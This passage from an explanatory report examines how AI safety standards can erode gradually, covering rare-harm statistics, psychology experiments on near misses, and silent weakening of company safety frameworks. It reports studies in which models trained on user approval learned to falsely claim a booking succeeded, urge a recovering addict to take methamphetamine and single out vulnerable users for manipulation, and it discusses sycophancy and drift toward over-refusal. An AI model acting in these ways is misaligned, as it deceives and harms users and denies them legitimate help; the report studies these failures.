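That is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire, and recommends drawing on whatever else is known. In this case, plenty was known. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman cites a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 25. He thought a failure rate of one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets,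 and that less than one in 100 might be achievable with special care.

Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. The flight record could hardly settle the disagreement, because even at a risk of one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%. To establish the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

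A safety record also depends on what counts as a failure. The shuttle's record was spotless if only lost shuttles counted, even though its O-rings had eroded. Feynman describes a similar case in the main engines, whose turbine blades kept cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration treated a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition no engine has yet failed."

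A chatbot has far more conversations than the shuttle had flights. A million conversations without a certain kind of harm would suggest that the harm occurs in at most about three in a million, if someone would have noticed it and the chatbot had stayed the same. Both conditions are hard to meet. Every update changes the product, so strictly speaking the count restarts, though in practice the old record keeps some of its value if the change really is small.

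Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The lack of such incidents in the company's own monitoring was therefore very little evidence that these harms weren't occurring.

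### Harms that affect few users

OpenAI began publishing figures for such conversations later that year. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the signs. People everywhere experience psychosis and mania, and some of them use chatbots. OpenAI calls the estimate an initial analysis that may "change materially", and says its detection method has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases.

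Suppose OpenAI tests an update on 10,000 randomly chosen users. About seven would show these signs in a given week. If the update upset all seven and they switched from approving of the chatbot to disapproving, average approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

Counting the signs directly would help, but not enough with only 10,000 users on each version. If the update doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14% and the company detected every case, it would expect seven cases in one group and 14 in the other, and would still miss the difference about two times in three. To detect a doubling reliably, it would need about 34,000 users in each group. A company of OpenAI's size could easily manage that, so the main obstacle would be failing to measure the right thing. Detecting a rise of a tenth would take about 2.4 million users per group, even though a rise that size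 would mean another 56,000 people across all of ChatGPT's users.

Changes in the rate of rarer harms are even harder to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful answers. This result is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 200 rather than one in 100. But it is only weak evidence that the rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, because a model with the higher rate would be 77% as likely to produce it. For harm rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers would not double the odds in favour of a model with half the rate.

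One way around this is to test models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. OpenAI does this with more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. An October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable answers from 27% to 92%, according to OpenAI's own automated scoring. Such a test can reveal a large change with far fewer conversations, but only for a harm that someone has already thought to test for. It also cannot show how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

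### Choosing the version people like most

Companies often build several candidates for an update and choose one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions, kept a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. One stood out because users preferred it and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company picks the most engaging of eight candidates, whose engagement and safety each follow a bell curve. The correlation between the two is −0.3, so more engaging candidates have a fairly weak tendency to be less safe. The most engaging of the eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean for engagement. Multiplying this by −0.3 gives an average safety loss of 0.43 standard deviations, which typically puts the winner about a third of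 the way up the safety ranking.

If the next eight candidates were all variations on the winner, with the same spread and correlation, safety would fall by another 0.43 standard deviations on average. After five rounds, the total drop would be about 2.1 standard deviations, even though nobody wanted a less safe product or deliberately made any candidate worse.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which OpenAI has not published. If it were +0.3, choosing the most engaging candidate would improve safety by the same amount. Engineers may also make the whole batch safer each time, which would offset the loss. Screening for safety first, as OpenAI did, also changes the result. If the company in this example kept the four safest of its eight candidates and then chose the most engaging, the winner would be roughly 0.6 standard deviations safer than the average candidate. But a screen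 protects only against the dangers it measures. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that April, so it could not use its safety scores to reject a candidate for being sycophantic.

### What a fixed floor costs

A fixed floor on safety scores would prevent some of these losses, but it can also preserve a bad rule. Suppose a company's first model refused many harmless questions about medicines, and its safety test counted every refusal as a pass. A later version that answered those questions well would score lower, and the floor would block it even though the change was sensible.

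A model can start refusing more harmless requests even when its safety test works properly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that the model's main text-safety result improved by about eight percentage points over its predecessor, but that unjustified refusals got slightly worse because the model was more likely to refuse sensitive requests. Small changes can add up in this direction too. If each update were allowed to refuse 2% more harmless requests than the last, the chatbot could be refusing almost 50% more of them after 20 updates. A company that wants to avoid both kinds of drift needs a limit on over-refusal as well as a minimum safety standard, and a way to change either when it has good evidence.

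These calculations show that safety can erode even when every update passes its checks, but they are not evidence that this has happened at any company. The 2% losses and the correlation of −0.3 are made up, and a real company's updates might make its product safer on average. Finding out would require testing old and new versions on the same questions.

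## Experiments on gradual change, near misses and user approval

The people running safety tests might notice a slow decline in safety and object to it, even when the product passes every test. Psychologists have tested how people react when standards slip a little at a time, or when a risky decision happens to do no harm. Computer scientists have trained language models to win people's approval and measured how this affected the models' honesty.

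### Watching someone else's standards slip

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, addresses gradual erosion most directly, but it is also the hardest paper to trust. It reported four experiments in which people checked estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round and reach $14 at the same point. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates, about 40% too high. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

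In the first experiment, participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer double-checked 10% of the time and charged them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore earned 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents, for an average gain of only 6 cents. Later experiments changed the payments.

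| Experiment | Participants | How approvers earned money | Inflated estimates approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 148 | Share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | (same) | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

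At the end of the second experiment, participants made their own estimates and earned money only if they were close. The group that had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the other group guessed $10.23. The gradual group had apparently lost some sense of what $10 in pennies looks like, rather than recognising a lie and accepting it. In the third experiment, people in the gradual group decided faster and, when asked to complete fragments such as "FR___", wrote fewer words like "fraud". Gino and Bazerman concluded that people who see a standard decline gradually are partly unaware that anything unethical is happening.

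### Whether the 2009 results hold up

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an 18-month investigation by its business school found that she had committed research misconduct (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino denies the allegations and sued the university. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims, but stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim. The disputed papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so Harvard's finding does not cover the 2009 paper (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

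Bazerman has said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in the 2009 paper, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment, which did not confirm the original finding. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them.

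The paper should count as very weak evidence until someone else reproduces its results, because there is no data to re-examine, a replication failed and a co-author has withdrawn his support. The failed replication does not show that anyone falsified data. The original groups had fewer than 40 people each, and results from groups that small often fail to replicate for innocent reasons.

Losing it does limited damage to the case for gradual erosion, because neither Vaughan's account of NASA nor the arithmetic of moving baselines relies on it. But there is no longer good experimental support for the narrower claim that a reviewer will accept a change someone else makes in ten small steps when they would have rejected it in one.

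### From small transgressions to large ones

In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) ran four studies in which people had several chances to cheat, and concluded that small indiscretions led to larger ones. Big Think quotes researchers' figures from an experiment of this design, in which half the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had been unable to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated in the last.

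That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradual change. Only one group had practice at cheating, so the difference might have appeared even if the reward had been $2.50 from the start.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their actions are acceptable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, they could also prevent cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before the opportunity arose. This idea drew partly on work by Gino, who is not an author of the paper.

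Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, studied how people behave when the same chance to cheat keeps recurring. In their pilot experiment, 36 students judged which side of a box contained more dots. In the paid round, "right" earned ten times as much as "left", whether or not it was true. By the end, 19 of the 36 were answering "right" every time. The earliest of them switched on the third trial and the latest on the 89th. On trials where "right" was false, these students took 0.66 seconds to answer before switching and 0.39 seconds afterwards, which Reeck and Ariely interpret as a sign that they had stopped deliberating.

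People also speed up at any dull, repetitive task, and a student who realises on the third trial that accuracy doesn't affect the pay is hardly an example of gradual drift. Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of earlier experiments is more relevant to gradual erosion, because it found that people were more likely to end up cheating continuously when conditions changed gradually. Ariely also co-wrote the disputed 2012 paper with Gino and Bazerman. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, the blog that first published the allegations, says that as far as its writers know, none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data in question. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data and code for their new experiments, so others can check them.

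Köbis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). As PsyPost describes the task, players bid against each other and could bribe an official. Some could offer a private holiday straight away, which guaranteed an advantage in later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and offer the holiday afterwards. The total cost was the same. Across four experiments, people were more likely to commit the severe bribery when they could do it in a single step.

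One possible reason is that a gradual route gives people more chances to stop. In Köbis's game, each step was a fresh decision to do something plainly corrupt. A company that has to approve twenty separate relaxations of its safeguards likewise has twenty chances to refuse, provided its staff recognise each one as a relaxation. If they do, a major safeguard may be more likely to disappear through a single deliberate decision by an executive than through a series of small steps.

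Experiments on cheating have also often failed to replicate. In a well-known study from 2008, people cheated less after a moral reminder. When 25 research groups repeated it with thousands of participants, the reminder made almost no difference. Overall, the studies moderately support the idea that dishonesty becomes easier with repetition, but they conflict on whether a gradual path leads to worse behaviour than a sudden opportunity. They also involve people who cheat for money and generally know they are cheating, whereas an engineer who removes an annoying warning may believe that users will be better off.

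### Near misses

Experiments on near misses avoid that difficulty, because nobody in them has to be dishonest. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not, such as the O-ring damage that NASA's engineers kept finding after safe flights.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess the fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a fault, but the spacecraft still worked because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission,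 and lower after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

Organisations that judge managers this way will reward people who skip checks, as long as nothing goes wrong. The same study also suggests that near misses make people more willing to take the same risk again. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe storm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those without that information.

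Both groups gave the risk as 40% when asked. If that was their real estimate, the safe trips had made them more willing to accept the danger without changing how large they thought it was. This would help distinguish normalization of deviance from learning, because people who learn from experience should revise their estimate. But the participants may have been repeating the figure they were given. At a 40% risk, three safe trips in a row would happen only about one time in five (0.6³), so someone who saw that record could reasonably suspect that the rover was tougher than the official figure implied.

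Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later studied decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

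Suppose an AI company's filter for dangerous chemistry questions fails for a weekend, and nobody asks such a question. The company could report either that no harmful answers reached users or that, for two days, anyone who asked would have received one. The experiments suggest that managers who read the first report would be more willing to relax the filter.

This is the best experimental evidence for the psychological part of Vaughan's theory. Some participants were professionals in the industry she studied, and the effect appeared in several settings. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the same few researchers did much of the work. Participants received a clear account of the near miss, whereas a company may never find out that its chatbot had one.

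### When clear cases become rare

People's standards can also become stricter without their noticing. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became scarcer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers had warned them or had paid them to be consistent.

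The team found the same shift in judgements about threatening faces and research ethics. When participants saw fewer clearly unethical research proposals, they started rejecting ambiguous ones. Similarly, as a chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers, its safety reviewers might start to class borderline answers as dangerous, and the chatbot would end up refusing harmless requests. A later decision to loosen the rules could then be a correction of this unnoticed tightening.

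In another experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. This suggests that people judge each case against others they have seen recently, so their standards can move in either direction. If the worst cases that reach a team keep getting worse, an answer that alarmed the team last year may come to look ordinary. Reviewers may become stricter about the remaining cases if filters remove the worst ones before anyone sees them.

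The participants had no written definition of blue to consult. A company with detailed rules and worked examples of acceptable answers should drift less, although the people who rewrite those rules are making the same kind of judgement.

### Models trained to win approval

A product can also get worse while everyone's standards stay the same. Experiments that train models on human approval test how an optimisation target (the score that training is designed to raise) affects the product. They involve no company staff, so they cannot show what staff come to accept.

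*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes the basic experiment. The researchers started with small language models that already had ordinary safety training and trained them further on approval from simulated users, in settings such as emotional support and booking travel. Some models learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In one exchange, a model told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

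The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models still learned to pick out those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using another model to remove bad conversations from it, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

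Real products use similar signals. OpenAI, for example, included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the rewards for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. But it combined them with several other rewards, whereas Williams and colleagues optimised much more narrowly for approval. Their result shows that the incentive exists and that a model can learn to act on it, but not how strongly it affects a commercial chatbot.

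In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of competition, Batu El and James Zou had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained the models on the versions a simulated audience preferred. The models had instructions to stay truthful. In sales, a 6.3% increase in success came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

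These are relative changes, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base, so the last figure does not mean that most posts were false. The models gained strikingly little in return. A manager who saw only the sales figures would have approved the new version without knowing about the trade-off.

Both studies used other language models in place of human users, and simulated users may be easier to fool or flatter than people. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic version, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

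Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings, but they showed that real people can prefer the version that serves them worse. An A/B test based on user preference would therefore tend to favour that version. The training experiments used small, old models. A newer model might resist the pressure better or exploit it more skilfully, but it would not remove the users' preference.

### From an hour in a laboratory to years in a company

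The psychology experiments have an advantage over studies of companies because the researchers know the right answer. They know that the jar holds $10 and that the storm has a 40% chance of wrecking the rover. When a company allows its chatbot to answer more questions about medicines, people may disagree about whether the new rule is worse. The experiments can show that people fail to notice a decline, but researchers can't use them to determine whether a particular change at a company was a decline or a recalibration.

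The effects could be stronger or weaker over longer periods. Participants in a laboratory have an hour or so to get used to something, while company staff have years. But staff also have time to read complaints, hear from outside critics and change their minds, and unlike participants judging a jar, they can look up their earlier decisions. Those records help only if somebody consults them, and a record of past approvals can also reassure people, as it did at NASA.

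These experiments include nothing like staff turnover, which brings in people who have not lived through the gradual change and might be shocked by its result. At NASA, however, alarmed newcomers tended to go along with their colleagues.

Most participants decided alone, whereas companies usually have several people review a change. Suppose three reviewers must all agree before the Mars rover drives into the storm, and each decides independently at the rates Dillon and Tinsley found. All three would agree about 0.2% of the time (0.13³) without the reassuring record and about 42% of the time (0.75³) with it. Requiring unanimity would therefore stop most of the risky drives that a single reviewer would have allowed, but a much smaller share if every reviewer had seen the same run of near misses.

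Real reviewers are not independent either. They talk to each other, defer to senior colleagues and may assume someone else has checked. If they simply followed the first person to speak, the figure would go back up to 75%. OpenAI's practice of drawing reviewers from different departments should help if they bring different evidence and any one of them can delay a change, but it will help much less if they all read the same two-page summary.

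## Company safety frameworks compared version by version

Published policies cover a much longer period than an hour in a laboratory. Several of the twelve AI developers with a safety framework have rewritten it more than once, so anyone can compare versions and look for weakened promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) does this systematically, and also checks whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have known what had changed.

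Others had already done parts of this work. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a website that logs edits to their policies, including unannounced ones. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and listed the changes two companies made to theirs during the study. According to Zhu, they observed that without changelogs an outsider cannot tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it. But a score describes a framework at one moment, and a log of edits doesn't show how much of the change the company disclosed.

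### Counting silent revisions

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions line by line.

Zhu compared individual commitments, meaning any statements in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as firm as "must" or as loose as "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it. Zhu classed a commitment as relocated if it now appeared only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations, and as added if it had no counterpart in the older version. Commitments that became stricter in one respect and laxer in another counted as weakened.

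A change counted as material only if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's changelog or announcement. Meta's 2026 framework changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog gives both phrases, so this change was announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access for its model releases. Its 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and this is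 a silent revision because none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions it.

Zhu calculates the share of silent changes in two ways. The strict rate counts both partly announced and unannounced changes as silent, while the lenient rate counts only unannounced ones. Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate is (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

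| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
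| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Companies published an account of what changed for eight revisions. Those accounts left out 64% of the 392 material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so no rate can be calculated for it.

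Longer accounts did not necessarily cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and left two-thirds of the changes unmentioned on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, divided into six items, and left about half unmentioned. Across the eight revisions, the number of separate items in an account predicted its completeness better than its word count did, but eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

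Anthropic has also published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its revisions. By definition these revisions have no silent changes, and Zhu left them out of the totals. To check the assumption, Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. With only the prose summaries published alongside it, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading. Anthropic's list of versions links to redlines for the small revisions that followed version 3.0 but has none for version 3.0 itself, which changed far more.

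### More weakening than strengthening

Zhu reports that 230 of 306 traced changes, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. (The rows above add up to 307, but the difference is too small to matter.) Weakening outnumbered strengthening in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and a small revision by xAI in late 2025. No single company accounts for the 75% share, which stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is excluded.

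The 75% figure leaves out 173 additions, which had no earlier version to compare with. Counting them all as strengthenings would reduce weakenings to about 48% of all changes, but it would overstate the strengthening, because a new sentence can be as vague as "we may consider". Even so, frameworks that lost many old commitments also gained many new ones, so it isn't fair to summarize the study as finding that three-quarters of changes weaken the rules.

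The counts also don't reflect how important each change is. Microsoft's change from six months to twelve counts as one weakening, and so does the loss of a promise to delete a dangerous model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could use them to run it. Judging whether safeguards have eroded therefore requires reading the changes themselves.

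Some changes removed numbers that an outsider could have checked. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a model that has been used this way, and to acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". The older wording covered a model that could have this effect even if nobody had used it that way yet, but the newer wording appears to apply only after someone has.

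Several companies also made their safeguards depend on their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, a change listed in its changelog. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version allows the company to consider, when making deployment decisions, how much risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

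Each of these clauses is defensible, because a company that holds back alone may lose influence without making anyone safer. But together they make the standard for safeguards depend on what competitors do. If one developer lowers its safeguards, another may have grounds to lower its own, and a third can then cite both.

Companies sometimes change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But in March 2025, Meta's replacement narrowed the scope of its whole framework, which no longer covered models that only matched the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

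### Why the weakenings are less visible

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account, though some of these comparisons rest on only two or four strengthenings. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 showed this gap even though it strengthened more commitments (ten) than it weakened (six). Its account made eight of the strengthenings clear but none of the weakenings.

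Zhu considers two explanations from organisational theory, structural secrecy and decoupling. Under structural secrecy, the people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind, such as making safeguards "less prescriptive", and overlook individual commitments that changed as a result. This would explain why companies only partly announced a third of all material changes, but not why they would overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings. Decoupling does explain this, because an organisation that displays its rules to satisfy outsiders has an incentive to advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu therefore thinks decoupling fits this imbalance better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures.

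The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears because companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The larger gap in the headline figures comes from cases where a company named the subject of a change without making clear that the rule had loosened. That still misleads readers, but it is a much subtler fault than leaving the change out.

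Decoupling also concerns what a company does, which Zhu did not observe. A company could be vague about weakening a rule and still follow the stricter version, or it could announce the change in full after ignoring the old rule for years.

### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Other Claude models repeated the coding, recoded the disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a separate sample of 50. No human other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu had written the codebook and proposed the hypothesis.

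Using an Anthropic product to judge Anthropic and its rivals creates a conflict of interest. There is little sign that this favored Anthropic, since its version 3.0 has one of the highest shares of weakening in the study. But models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, and the difference in visibility between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. The review process cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most traced changes were weakenings therefore looks fairly solid. The strict rate looks somewhat less solid, and the difference in visibility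 looks the least solid of the three.

Zhu had no comparison group either. Nobody has measured how many changes to safety rules go unannounced at airlines or drug companies, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The study also cannot show why companies changed their commitments. That requires a case in which the people responsible explained their reasons, and the best documented is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

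### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that models above a certain capability level would need. ASL-3, for example, covers models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to protect them.

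Anthropic narrowed the promise in October 2024 with version 2.0. If the company could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Its chief executive and another senior official could approve temporary measures that were simpler but gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account and coded it as a silent weakening.

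The 2024 change was only a partial retreat from the idea of a pause. The main elements of the original policy remained through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under that version, from May 2025, Anthropic would still stop training a sufficiently capable model until it had adequate security. The temporary measures may have been a sensible alternative to stopping work over a short delay.

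Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying only if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay as necessary until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's reporting, says that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the new policy.

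Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The roadmap's first results are mildly encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

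Anthropic announced the removal of the pause and explained it at length. But the same revision also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved promises about security audits into a separate compliance document. Zhu found that Anthropic identified neither change in its account. Public argument concentrated on the removal of the pause.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

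Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported to find out more also gave ambiguous results.

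The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and increasingly prioritised competitiveness, whereas Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act. The last reason was that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

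Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the old policy worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. Making models resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons required work by many teams with other priorities, and he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

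He thinks the later levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required protection by then without a pause that could last years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Declaring that a model had the dangerous capabilities could have seriously damaged the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked them. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

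A very strict rule can make people less honest about whether it applies. This is a serious argument for recalibration, and one that an observer comparing policy texts would probably miss. The temptation to understate a model's abilities is also evidence of production pressure, since it existed only because pausing would have been so expensive. Removing the required pause makes it easier to report the risk honestly, but also easier to go ahead after reporting it.

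Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also quoted in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. He added that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported.

Jared Kaplan's claim holds if a pause by Anthropic would only let less careful companies take its place. It is less convincing if a pause would alert governments or put pressure on rivals. Karnofsky considered that possibility and thought a unilateral pause would mostly look like "crying wolf" while the evidence of danger was unclear. He accepted that a pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm but did not want Anthropic to be bound to one in advance.

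### The critics' answer

Critics objected that Anthropic had changed more than the details of its policy. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one wrote that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and had encouraged them to hold Anthropic to it. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise, and that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned but not to abandon the principle that dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause.

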